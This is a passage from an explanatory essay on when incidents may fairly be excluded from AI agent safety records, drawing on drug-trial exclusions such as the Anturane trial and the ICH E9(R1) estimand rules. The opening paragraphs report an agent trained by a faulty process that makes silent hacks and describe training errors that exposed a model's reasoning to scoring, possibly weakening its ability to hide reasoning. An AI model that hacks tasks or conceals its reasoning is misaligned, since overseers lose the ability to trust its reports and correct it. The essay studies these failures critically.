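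The same difficulty arises in the record, because every run of the finished model uses the weights the bug altered. Excluding the runs affected by the bug would leave none to measure. A comparison run can estimate how much more often the faulty training leads to silent hacks, but it can't identify which of the 46 hacks would have happened anyway. The developer can retrain from a copy of the weights saved before the bug, or try to train the habit out, but either approach produces a model with different weights, whose behaviour needs to be measured again.

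This kind of accident has also affected released models. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an error had let its scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems, and it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much this had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it had plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it. An operator who wanted to excuse an incident because of this error would have to say what the model would have done without it, which even Anthropic doesn't know.

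### When each failure has a new cause

xAI called the July episode an isolated incident, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In a narrow sense it was, because the May change and the July update were different faults and xAI repaired each one. But the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. That makes three faults in Grok's instructions in about half a year. A buyer who knows that all three are fixed still wants to know how soon to expect a fourth.

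Grok had three new faults from January to July 2025, or about 0.43 a month. With so few events, this estimate is very rough. If faults arrive independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 11 months to five every four months. Even the lowest rate in that range gives a 41% chance of at least one new fault in the following six months. The calculation probably overstates the danger somewhat, because people tend to do it only for companies that have just had a run of incidents. A better measure would count faults over a period chosen in advance and divide by the number of updates, since a company that changes its bot every day has more chances to break it than one that changes it monthly.

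Repairs can lower this rate if they address what the faults have in common. Stricter review of prompt edits would help against another unauthorised change, but it might not have stopped the July update, which brought back old instructions through a code change. Publishing the prompt has the same limitation if other code can add to it. Testing every update on a few hundred real threads before release would have had a good chance of catching the problem in both months, whatever its source. Weapons testers have developed explicit rules for how much credit a repair deserves before anyone has seen it work.

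Anthropic's training errors show the same pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the error affecting Mythos Preview was at least the second independent one to expose a model's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the scoring process. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. Before that, Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because the company was unclear about whether preventing this was a priority. Redwood treats the repetition as evidence about Anthropic's processes, but adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case and probably takes more care over things it does rely on.

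Redwood suggests that checking 100 random examples of what the scoring code received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92 to the power of 100). The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the earlier error. Anthropic could have found that one more easily by sampling mainly from the end of training, where most of the affected examples were.

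## The Anturane heart trial: patients removed from the count after they died

Amazon, xAI and Anthropic each investigated their own failures, and outsiders could check only parts of what they reported. Drug companies also study their own products, but a regulator can demand the original records. Ciba-Geigy sold the gout drug sulfinpyrazone as Anturane and wanted to offer it to people who had survived a heart attack. In 1980 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined the records of a trial of Anturane. FDA reviewers concluded that the drug's apparent success depended on which deaths the organisers had left out and how they had classified the rest.

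### Randomisation and intention-to-treat

When doctors choose who gets a new drug, they may give it to stronger patients, who would have lived longer anyway. A randomised trial leaves the choice to chance. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in age, smoking habits and severity of disease, and in things nobody thought to measure. A difference in deaths then comes from either the treatment or luck, and statisticians can calculate the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large. This is called the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

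The reasoning holds only for the groups as they were randomly assigned. Researchers may want to leave out patients who later stop taking their pills or turn out not to have met the entry conditions. But Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009), in *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, point out that such patients are unlikely to resemble the ones who remain. They may have dropped out because their illness flared up or the side effects were severe.

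Suppose 1,000 patients get a useless drug, another 1,000 get a placebo, and 100 people die in each group. Fifty frail patients stop taking the drug because it upsets their stomachs, and 20 of them are among the 100 who die. If the researchers drop all 50 for not completing the treatment, the drug group has 80 deaths among 950 people, or 8.4%, compared with 10% on placebo. The drug would then appear to prevent about one in six deaths.

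Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this mistake by keeping every participant in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. Lewis and Machin (1993), in *Intention to treat*, present it as a way to protect a trial's conclusions when some patients fail the entry conditions, abandon the treatment or have incomplete records, as happens in almost every trial. American and Nordic regulators had endorsed it in guidelines a few years earlier, but well after the Anturane trial.

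With this method, patients who never took the drug dilute its measured effect, so the result describes the effect of prescribing the drug, which may differ from the effect of taking it. Either can be worth knowing, and statisticians now ask researchers to say in advance which effect, or "estimand", they want to estimate.

### From a promising result to a refusal

The main account of what went wrong is *Data Quality*, a set of slides by Robert Temple, who reviewed the trial for the FDA. It gives one side's version, but it includes the death counts and long extracts from the agency's refusal letter.

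The Anturane Reinfarction Trial of the drug sulfinpyrazone began in September 1975. It enrolled more than 1,500 people aged 45 to 70, who were supposed to enter 25 to 35 days after a heart attack. The drug affects platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, so there was reason to hope it would prevent second heart attacks. The organisers planned to count all deaths from cardiovascular causes, though Temple says the protocol was vague about this. The trial was double-blind, meaning neither patients nor their doctors were meant to know who was getting the drug.

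In July 1977, after an average follow-up of 8.4 months, the organisers' interim result showed 48.5% fewer cardiac deaths on the drug. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it the following February. Ciba-Geigy applied for approval in 1978, but the FDA's outside advisers wanted to see the completed trial. In November 1979 the advisers recommended approval for preventing sudden death in the first six months after a heart attack. This claim was much narrower than the one the trial was designed to test, and nobody had specified the six-month window in advance.

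The journal published the final report in January 1980 with a supportive editorial. In March a senior FDA official gave the reviewers four weeks to decide. They took six weeks and refused approval.

### The nine missing deaths

The final report listed 62 cardiac deaths on placebo and 43 on Anturane. The groups were about the same size, so this was a reduction of about 31% (p = 0.058). But the organisers had left out nine other patients who died, saying they were ineligible or had not taken their pills. Eight of the nine were on Anturane and one was on placebo.

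| Deaths counted | Placebo | Anturane | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 62 | 43 | 31% | 0.058 |
| With the nine ineligible or non-compliant patients restored | 63 | 51 | 19% | above 0.2 |
| With all excluded deaths restored | 82 | 65 | 21% | 0.162 |

The last row includes another 33 deaths, nearly all of which the organisers had left out under a seven-day rule. They ignored deaths in a patient's first seven days on treatment, because the drug took about a week to affect platelets, and deaths more than seven days after a patient stopped, because the effect would have worn off. Temple considers this rule controversial but not critical, and the death counts support his view. Of the 33 deaths, 19 were on placebo and 14 on the drug, about the same proportion as among the other deaths, and restoring them slightly improves the drug's result.

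Three of the nine patients removed from the count were found after death not to have taken their medicine, some of which was still in their rooms. The other six had another illness, had entered the trial too long after their heart attack or were ineligible for some other reason. All of this may have been true, but a random pick of nine from the 114 deaths in the table's second row would include at least eight from the drug group only about once in 150 attempts.

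Temple calls the removals "to be blunt, ridiculous", but does not say that anyone cheated. The trial had distinguished academic advisers, and the FDA never learned exactly how the bias arose. An analyst who might have explained it died in a car accident while the agency was discovering the problems.

Even with the nine deaths restored, Anturane may still have helped somewhat, but the trial was too small to show whether it did. With 51 deaths against 63, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 44% fewer deaths on the drug to 17% more.

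### Why it matters when a patient leaves the count

Suppose each group in a trial has 800 patients, of whom 80 will die, and 40 patients in each group entered too late after their heart attack. If the late entrants die at the same rate as everyone else, four of them will die. An organiser who checks the dates at the start and removes all 40 is left with 76 deaths among 760 patients in each group, which is still 10%. An organiser who checks the dates only when somebody dies removes just the four who died, leaving 76 deaths among 796 patients, or 9.5%. The entry rule is the same in both cases, but the second death rate is lower because the 36 late entrants who survived are still counted.

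This is the same mistake as deleting an AI agent's five bug-related incidents and keeping the 395 harmless runs that the bug also affected. In a trial, removing deaths from the count does less damage if the organisers treat both groups alike, because both death rates fall by similar amounts. If they remove a larger share of the deaths in the drug group, the drug appears to help even if it has no effect.

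Someone who removes a patient after the patient has died also knows more than they should. Before the trial begins, nobody can tell whether excluding a particular patient will make the drug look better or worse, but removing a dead patient from the drug group always makes it look better. Temple regards such removals as a fatal flaw when the people deciding know which treatment each patient had. The FDA could not establish whether the committee that first reviewed the deaths in this trial knew that.

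Leaving out patients who didn't take their pills can also bias a trial, though it seems more defensible because a drug can't help someone who doesn't take it. People who skip their medicine may differ from other patients in ways that affect survival. The evidence comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a placebo-controlled trial of 8,341 men who had survived heart attacks. According to *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, clinicians judged how much each man had taken by looking at his pill bottles at every visit. Temple notes that men who took their pills faithfully survived better both on the drug clofibrate and on placebo. The placebo had no active ingredient, so most of that difference presumably came from other differences between the men. Removing non-takers who died from one group therefore makes the rest of that group look healthier, regardless of the drug's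 effect.

### What counted as a sudden death

The recommendation for approval rested on a second result. The report listed 24 sudden deaths on placebo and 6 on Anturane in the first six months. If the drug had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 trials.

The result was odd from the start because a drug that acts on platelets should mainly prevent heart attacks, but the trial showed no sign of fewer repeat attacks. Then the National Institutes of Health told the FDA that the cause of death listed for one patient had changed. Temple says he hadn't known until then how unstable such classifications could be. Ciba-Geigy's first submission had also omitted the forms on which doctors described each patient's last hours, and an FDA reviewer had to demand them.

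The organisers defined a sudden death as one within 60 minutes of the first symptoms, or one that nobody witnessed, unless a post-mortem showed a heart attack. The forms showed that they applied this definition inconsistently. They classified one placebo patient, who died after three and a half hours of chest pain, as a sudden death. Two other patients each had a second heart attack during the trial. The one on Anturane died 26 days later, and the organisers attributed the death to the attack. The one on placebo died after 20 days, and the organisers recorded a sudden death, apparently unrelated to the attack.

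A few errors went against the drug, but the refusal letter says nearly all favoured it. After Temple had checked about half of the trial's deaths, the count of early sudden deaths had moved from 24 on placebo and 6 on the drug to 18 on placebo and 11 on the drug. If the drug had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 11 would occur by chance about one time in four.

The second pair of numbers is not a corrected result, and the FDA did not try to produce a definitive count. Temple did the audit alone, knew which treatment each patient had received and concentrated on early sudden deaths, where he already suspected a problem. There is good reason to distrust judgements made under those conditions. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which trials whose assessors knew the treatment, or might have known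 it, exaggerated its benefit on subjective outcomes. The odds ratios in those trials were on average 0.64 times those in trials with properly blinded assessors, where a lower ratio means a larger apparent benefit. An FDA reviewer might instead have understated the benefit. The audit does show that two readers of the same forms could disagree about enough deaths to make the main finding disappear.

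Temple concluded that trials should avoid classifying causes of death where possible. The agency came to prefer counting all deaths, or all cardiovascular deaths without dividing them further. A death is hard to misclassify when every cause counts, but if many patients die of things the drug could not affect, those deaths add noise and can hide a real benefit. Counting all of an AI agent's incidents, whatever their cause, has the same strength and weakness.

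### How much exclusions usually change

The Anturane trial is memorable partly because it is extreme. To find out how excluding patients usually affects results, Nüesch and colleagues gathered 167 trials of treatments for arthritis of the hip or knee, in which patients rated their own pain. Only 39 trials clearly included every patient in the analysis. The other 128 either left some patients out or were unclear about whether they had.

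On average, treatments looked better in the trials with exclusions, by 0.13 standard deviations of the pain score. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.29 better to 0.04 worse, so the difference could be due to chance. These treatments typically have small effects, and Nüesch and colleagues estimated that a difference of 0.13 is a quarter to a half of a typical benefit.

The difference also varied widely around this average. The 167 trials came from 14 meta-analyses, each covering one kind of treatment. Across the meta-analyses, the difference ranged from 0.82 more benefit in trials with exclusions to 0.35 less. It was statistically significant in five, and in one of those five the trials with exclusions showed less benefit. Applying a standard correction to a particular trial would therefore not reliably give the right answer.

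Abraha and colleagues (2015) found a larger average effect in a study of 202 drug trials, according to *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* (Mickenautsch, Rupf and colleagues, 2022). Trials that departed from standard intention-to-treat had odds ratios 0.80 times as large as those that followed it (95% interval 0.69 to 0.94). If trials that followed the standard found an odds ratio of 0.75 for a bad outcome, trials that departed from it would on average find 0.60.

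Both studies are weakened by comparing different trials, because a team that excludes patients may be careless in other ways too. In the arthritis study, trials with exclusions were older on average and less often reported proper safeguards against doctors guessing the next patient's treatment. Adjusting for those safeguards changed the average very little, however. Page and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of bias in trials and judged the influence of missing and excluded patients unclear.

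A better method is to take the same trials and put the missing patients back. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Tierney, Vale and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that did this for 133 cancer trials. In 69% of them, the original researchers had excluded between 0.3% and 38% of patients, often more from the group receiving the new treatment. The project restored about 1,800 patients. Without them, the combined results would have favoured the new treatments, in most cases only slightly.

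Restoring the excluded patients might have affected how doctors read the evidence in one group of trials, on chemotherapy for soft tissue sarcoma. In the original analyses, the death rate with chemotherapy was 0.85 times the rate without it (p = 0.06). With the patients restored, it was 0.90 times (p = 0.16). The two estimates are close and neither is statistically significant, but a doctor could easily read the first as almost showing a benefit and the second as showing no clear benefit.

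These studies suggest that exclusions more often make a treatment look better than worse, usually by a modest amount. The bias varies so much in size and direction that readers can't assume it is harmless, or that it favours the sponsor, in a particular case.

### Excluding patients by a rule fixed beforehand

Some people should not be in a trial's results. In *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials*, Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues (2020) advise withdrawing participants who never had the infection a drug treats and leaving them out of the analysis. Keeping them can make an effective drug look weaker than it is. According to Temple, even the FDA does not always insist on strict intention-to-treat analysis.

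Tierney and colleagues describe an exclusion that is easy to defend. A trial for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, randomly assigned patients to chemotherapy or radiotherapy until the radiotherapy machine became unavailable in 1985. For about six months, every new patient got chemotherapy. Analysts later removed all of these patients, whether they had lived or died, because they had not been randomly assigned. The exclusion stemmed from a broken machine, which is much like a bug, but it depended on when patients entered the trial and not on their outcomes.

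Rehman and colleagues faced a harder case in their own trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in young people with HIV and chronic lung disease in Zimbabwe and Malawi. Clinics had used different instruments to measure height, which is part of the formula for lung function. When the researchers recalculated, they found that 11 of the 347 participants had lungs too healthy for the trial. They first thought to withdraw them, but the trial's independent safety board and steering committee advised keeping them in the main analysis, partly because lung function varies with the time of day and a test at another hour might have given a different result.

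The researchers decided whether to include the 11 participants before analysing the results, and reported the results both ways. The drug's estimated effect on the lung-function score was 0.06 with them and 0.07 without them, and neither figure showed a clear benefit. The researchers generally advise making this decision before finalising the analysis plan, without involving the sponsor, and publishing the result both ways. Current standards for trial protocols also require a definition of who will be in each analysis, and in which group (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*).

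A rule fixed beforehand can still distort a trial's results if the facts it depends on are discovered more often in one group. Hermann Brenner's group at the German Cancer Research Center made this complaint in 2025 about NordICC, a large trial of colonoscopy for detecting and preventing bowel cancer. Between 2009 and 2014, the trial's investigators drew people aged 55 to 64 from population registers and randomly invited a third of them to a colonoscopy. Anyone already diagnosed with bowel cancer was ineligible, because screening could not have prevented that cancer. But cancer registries record diagnoses late, so the investigators had to exclude some people after the trial had started. Brenner, Heisser and Hoffmeister (2025), in *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists*, infer an average delay of more than two years.

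The trial's investigators excluded 57 of 28,277 people in the invited group (0.20%) and 164 of 56,529 in the other group (0.29%). With random assignment the proportions should have been about equal, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. In *Accounting for differential exclusions in the Nordic-European initiative on colorectal cancer trial*, Brenner, Holland-Letz and colleagues (2025) calculate that the invited group should have had 82 exclusions, 25 more than it had. They suggest that some old diagnoses were redated when a colonoscopy confirmed them, so the cancers appeared to have arisen during the trial. Subtracting 25 cancers from the invited group's 259 raises the estimated reduction in cancer risk from the published 18% to 25%.

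If this is right, the exclusions made screening look *less* effective, and this could have happened without wrongdoing by anyone with an interest in the result. But the correction is uncertain. Brenner and colleagues had access only to published totals, so they could not identify any individual misdated cancers. They argue that their adjustment would be correct even if the gap arose by chance, because the invited group would then have had extra cancers soon after the trial began. This doesn't follow, because a group that happens to contain fewer people with an old diagnosis need not contain more people about to get a new one.

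The investigators' newer results do not settle the question. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports 19% fewer cancers in the invited group after 13 years and no significant reduction in deaths from bowel cancer. The limitations listed in AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* do not include the uneven exclusions. Subtracting the same 25 cancers from the 13-year counts would raise the reduction from about 18% to 23%, a smaller change than before because the trial has now recorded many more cancers.

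These percentages also measure the effect of offering a colonoscopy, and only 42% of the people invited accepted. The investigators estimate that the reduction would have been 45% if everyone had accepted. Someone deciding whether to have the procedure will care more about that figure, but it depends on extra assumptions about the people who declined.

A related dispute is whether a study of prevention should include people who already had undiagnosed cancer when the trial began. Brenner's group considers including them a bias. Haug, Song and Didelez (2025), in *No “prevalence bias” in randomized controlled trials on colorectal cancer screening*, reply that the research question needs clarifying first. Piccininni, Didelez and Stensrud (2025), in *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials*, show that much of the disagreement depends on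 whether the risks are compared as a ratio or a difference. The ten-year risk of cancer was 0.98% with an invitation to screening and 1.20% without one, a ratio of 0.82 and a difference of 0.22 percentage points. If 0.52% of people in each group already had cancer, excluding them leaves risks of 0.46% and 0.68%. The ratio falls to 0.68, but the difference is still 0.22 percentage points.

The same arithmetic applies to software. The invented agents A and B have 0.60 and 0.45 incidents per 1,000 tasks. If outages at a shared cloud provider caused 0.20 of each rate, excluding them leaves 0.40 and 0.25. The ratio of A's rate to B's rises from 1.33 to 1.6, but the difference is still 0.15 per 1,000 tasks. Even an exclusion that affects both products equally can change the headline ratio without changing how many incidents a buyer would avoid by choosing B.

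### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Intention-to-treat analysis protects a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but comparisons of agents' safety records are rarely like this, because customers choose their agents. If banks favour agent A and hobbyists favour agent B, the two will face different tasks, permissions and dangers, and counting every incident will not make their records comparable. It might even make the comparison worse. If a power failure hits a region where A has most of its customers, leaving out all runs during the failure, for both agents, would probably give a fairer picture of the software.

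Anturane was the same compound in 1975 and 1978, so an early death was still evidence about the drug. An old incident with an AI agent may involve code that its developer has since replaced, which is a reason to report recent versions separately.

Excluding an ineligible patient is most like excluding a task the agent was never meant to do, or a test with a wrong answer key, because the problem lies outside the product being tested. A bug in the agent's own scaffold is more like a faulty batch of pills, which is part of the product. An intention-to-treat analysis would still include patients who got the bad batch, and most people deciding whether to buy from that factory would want them included.

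Some comparisons of agents *are* randomised, and the medical rule applies to them almost unchanged. A company might randomly assign half its users to a new version of its agent. If the new version tends to crash on long and risky jobs, and the analysts drop every session that crashed, its remaining sessions will be easier than the old version's. The new version could then look safer merely because it fails early. Discarding and repeating test runs after a failure raises a similar problem.

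The Anturane trial resembles ordinary safety records in when exclusions are decided and who decides them. An operator usually looks for a bug after the harm has happened, knows that the agent is its own, and benefits if the incident is removed from the count. This biases the record even when the operator is honest and there is no randomized trial.

Suspicious exclusions are harder to spot in an agent's record than in a drug trial. The nine deaths left out of the Anturane count looked suspicious because the trial had a placebo group for comparison, and eight of the nine were in the same group. An operator with a single agent has no comparison group, so if it excludes eight of 51 incidents, outsiders can't tell whether eight is a lot.

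Operators could partly make up for this by hiding the outcome from the people who judge the cause. A reviewer would receive a mix of logs from failed and successful runs, all cut off before any damage occurred, and would decide only whether the bug had affected each run. The operator would then exclude every affected run or none, and publish the rate both ways. Some logs would still reveal the outcome, and reviewers couldn't use a shortened log to judge a bug that occurred at the moment of damage. It is safer to leave those incidents in the count and describe the bug beside it.

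## The trial guideline ICH E9(R1): five ways to treat an event that disturbs the measurement

The organisers of the Anturane trial chose which deaths to leave out after the patients had died. Drug regulators now expect companies to settle such questions before a trial begins by writing down an estimand, an exact description of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate. The rules are in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1), which supplements an older statistical guideline called E9. Both come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards.

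### What "count everyone" leaves unanswered

Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of prescribing a drug, including to patients who later stop taking it or add another. ICH kept this principle but questioned whether it always gives doctors and regulators the answer they most need. The usual alternative, per-protocol analysis, counts only the patients who followed the trial's rules, so it can make a drug look better than it is when frail patients stop taking it. ICH warns that the result can be severely biased and may not answer any relevant question.

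*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to manage fluids for patients having emergency bowel surgery. Hospitals need time to prepare, so the trial assigns patients to a method shortly before surgery, and some of the operations never happen. Neither method can affect a patient who has no operation, so including those patients makes the two methods look more alike than they are.

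The label on an analysis can also mislead readers about what it estimates. In an asthma trial that Kahan and colleagues discuss, researchers compared the drug dupilumab with a placebo and called their analysis intention-to-treat. But they set aside any measurement taken after a patient stopped the drug or received rescue treatment (extra medicine for a flare-up), and a statistical model in effect filled the gaps. Their result therefore estimated dupilumab's effect if everyone kept taking it and nobody received rescue treatment. Regulators in Europe, the United States, China and several other places now require companies to state their estimands, which makes this kind of mismatch easier to spot.

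An estimand specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary that compares the groups, and how to handle intercurrent events, which are events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. If a patient takes extra painkillers, their pain score no longer reflects the effect of the trial drug alone. If a patient dies before the last visit, they have no final score at all. Missing data are a separate problem. A patient who skips an appointment still had a level of pain that day, but nobody recorded it.

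### Agent A's bug under the five strategies

ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events, and a trial can use different strategies for different events. ICH wrote them for medicines, so applying them to an AI agent is an analogy. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review, provides a precedent by counting infrastructure failures among the intercurrent events in tests of agents. Another difference is that an estimand in a trial compares two treatments, while most of the figures below describe a single agent.

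In the invented record, the bug affected 400 of agent A's 20,000 runs and caused five of its 12 incidents. The other seven occurred in the 19,600 unaffected runs.

| Strategy | What it counts for agent A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Every incident | 12 in 20,000 (0.60 per 1,000) |
| Hypothetical | Incidents expected without the bug | About 0.36 per 1,000 |
| Composite | Every incident and every run the bug touched | 407 in 20,000 (about 20 per 1,000) |
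| While on treatment | Incidents before the bug struck | Requires the time of each fault |
| Principal stratum | Incidents in tasks that would trigger neither agent's bug | Requires knowing how each task would go on both agents |

Under the treatment policy strategy, the outcome counts whether or not the event happened. In a pain trial, a patient's score counts even if the patient took extra painkillers. For agent A, this strategy counts all 12 incidents and requires few assumptions, provided the operator kept recording after the bug occurred. If the bug also crashed the logging software, later incidents may be missing, which would make 12 too low.

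The hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the event. Researchers might ask how well a drug would have worked if rescue medication had not been available. For agent A, the simplest approach is to assume that the 400 affected runs would have had the same incident rate as the unaffected runs, 7 in 19,600. They would then have produced about 0.14 incidents instead of five, for a total of 7.14 in 20,000 tasks, or 0.36 per 1,000.

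That assumption could easily be wrong. If the bug cut off long messages, the affected tasks were probably longer and more complicated than the rest. If such tasks fail ten times as often even without the bug, the 400 runs would have produced about 1.4 incidents, and A's rate would be 0.42 incidents per 1,000 tasks. Agent B's rate was 0.40 after its one bug-related incident was excluded. ICH suggests checking how far an assumption can fail before the conclusion changes, which statisticians call a tipping-point analysis. Here, the conclusion changes if just two of A's 400 affected runs would have gone wrong without the bug, because A's rate would then be 0.45 and B would look safer again.

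A composite strategy treats the event itself as a bad outcome. A patient who stops taking a drug because of its toxic effects counts as a treatment failure, like one the drug did not help. If every run that the bug touched counts as a failure, agent A has 407 failures (400 plus 7 others), which is 34 times the treatment policy figure. ICH wants such scores to reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient. A bug that showed one customer's files to another would meet a similar standard, because all 400 runs would be breaches even if nobody complained. If the bug only garbled some file names in a log, the composite would be absurd, and it would also hide the serious incidents, because preventing all seven other failures would lower the total by less than 2%.

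The while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event. For a drug that eases the symptoms of terminally ill people, researchers may want to know how patients felt up to their deaths. The operator of agent A would count incidents up to the moment the bug occurred. To do this, the operator must know when each fault occurred and use a smaller unit than the task, such as the step, because an interrupted run is only part of a task. Suppose a normal run takes 50 steps and the bug occurred after 20 on average. If none of the affected runs had an incident before the bug, the record covers 988,000 steps with seven incidents, or 7.1 per million steps. But agents may do their riskiest work late in a job, such as deleting old files once the new ones are ready, in which case the steps before the bug are safer than average. A run in which the bug was present from the first step contributes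 no data.

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) included a similar rule in a study of AI agents. They followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each and recorded how often the agents went beyond their assigned folder, for example by searching the system. If a technical fault stopped an agent, its follow-up would end at its last completed task. No fault stopped any agent, so the rule didn't affect the results, but they had put it in the protocol before anyone could know whom it would favour.

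The principal stratum strategy is the hardest to apply. It restricts the question to a group of patients defined by what *would* happen to them under each treatment. A vaccine trial might ask how severe infections are among people who would catch the disease with or without the vaccine. Comparing the people who actually got infected in each group doesn't answer this, because the vaccine prevented some infections, so the infected people in the two groups aren't comparable. For agents A and B, the stratum could be the tasks that would trigger neither agent's bug, but each customer's task ran on only one agent, so we can't observe whether it would have triggered the other's bug.

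Medical researchers fill this gap with assumptions about the missing half. Vansteelandt and Van Lancker (2024), in *Chasing Shadows*, find some popular assumptions implausible and often inevitably violated. Software engineers can sometimes do better. If A's bug occurs whenever a message exceeds a certain length, and B's has an equally simple trigger, they can tell which tasks would trigger each bug without running them. But if a bug depends on what the agent happens to do halfway through, a second run of the same task may not trigger it.

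An example from Zhang shows why running the same tasks again isn't enough. An agent succeeds half the time and has a tool that doesn't affect its success, but it happens to call the tool only in runs that succeed. Comparing those runs with fresh runs of the same tasks without the tool would show a success rate of 100% with the tool and 50% without it. The tasks match, but the first group contains only runs selected by something that happened during them. Comparing only the runs in which a bug did not appear can mislead in the same way.

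### The dispute over hypothetical estimates

The COVID-19 pandemic made the choice of strategy urgent. Lockdowns closed trial sites and interrupted drug deliveries, so some patients missed doses for reasons unrelated to their treatment. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 10 points in the 80% of patients who get it without interruption and by 3 points in the 20% who lose their supply. The average across all patients is 8.6 points, which reflects the combined effect of the drug and the lockdown. A hypothetical analysis that assumes the two groups are otherwise alike gives 10.

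Qu and Lipkovich (2021), who worked for the drug company Eli Lilly, argue for the second kind of figure in *Implementation of ICH E9 (R1)*. They say trials should handle intercurrent events mainly by hypothetical strategies. They think a result that mixes in the disruption is hard to apply to any particular clinic, because doctors will prescribe the drug after the pandemic, in conditions unlike those of the trial. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) adds that patients deciding whether to take a medicine would benefit from knowing the effect of the medicine itself, though the word "hypothetical" puts some people off.

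Regulators accepted part of this reasoning when the war in Ukraine also disrupted trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Points to consider on the impact of the war in Ukraine* (2022) notes that companies had planned their trials to measure what the effects would be without such disruptions, and that this remained a valid goal. But the agency did not prescribe one strategy, and it told companies to record which data the war had affected and why.

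Removing the pandemic's effects from a trial result also requires deciding what conditions to assume instead. Van Lancker, Tarima and colleagues (2022) describe three options in *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In one, the virus arrives partway through the trial and people can catch it, but it causes no closures or shortages. In another, every patient joins after society has adapted to the virus. In the third, COVID-19 does not exist. They consider a hypothetical strategy plausible for closed clinics and interrupted supplies, but are less sure about using one for COVID-19 deaths in a heart trial that counts deaths. "Without the bug" is similarly vague, because it could mean agent A with that line of code corrected or agent A with an older version of the scaffold that had other faults.

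The main objection is that nobody can check the estimate. In the invented drug trial, the patients who lost their supply might have been mostly frail people who would have gained only 6 points from uninterrupted treatment. The correct hypothetical figure would then be 9.2 instead of 10, but nobody could tell this from the other patients' outcomes. *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that the main analysis of a trial use treatment policy, with a composite where an event such as death matters in itself. Three of the paper's seven authors work at the FDA.

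Patients who experience an intercurrent event can differ greatly from the rest. In EXSCEL, a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, people who stopped their assigned treatment had roughly five to ten times as many major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days as people who stayed on it. An analysis could be badly wrong if it assumed that those who stopped would have fared like the others had they stayed on treatment.

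Fleming and colleagues also doubt that many hypothetical results describe anyone's real situation. In trials for IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, some researchers stop counting patients once they start taking SGLT2 inhibitors, a newly approved kind of treatment. The result estimates how well the trial drug would work if those other drugs were unavailable, but doctors can now prescribe them. *The Role of Occlusion* (2022), a paper on cancer trials, takes a middle position. It says the method relies on strong assumptions and gives doubtful answers, but is useful where the trial itself makes patients behave unnaturally, because it at least addresses the right question.

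The two sides disagree less about outside disturbances. Fleming and colleagues would accept ending follow-up at Ukrainian sites after the invasion of February 2022. They would also let an HIV-prevention trial exclude everyone's follow-up during the peaks of COVID-19 waves, using criteria fixed in advance. Neither exclusion depends on which treatment a patient received. But they object to ending a patient's follow-up at a COVID-19 hospitalisation if the trial drug suppresses the immune system, because the drug may have contributed to the hospitalisation.

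Qu and Lipkovich also consider why a patient stopped treatment. For patients who stop because of side effects, they suggest assuming no benefit from the drug, or only the benefit of the doses taken. They would not normally assume that these patients could have carried on as planned. These assumptions are much less favourable to the drug than the word "hypothetical" might suggest.

A power failure at a cloud provider is an outside disturbance, like the war in Ukraine. A bug in A's scaffold is more like an infection in a patient whose immune system the trial drug has weakened, because the product contributed to the event. The bug may not even be an intercurrent event, since Qu and Lipkovich write that events belonging to the treatment should not count as intercurrent. If a trial defines its treatment as a new drug plus a standard drug at whatever dose the patient needs, a change in the standard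 drug's dose is part of the treatment, but it is an intercurrent event if the treatment is the new drug alone. Similarly, a scaffold bug is part of what a customer buys, but it is an outside disturbance to someone studying only the model.

### What drug companies did in 34 cases

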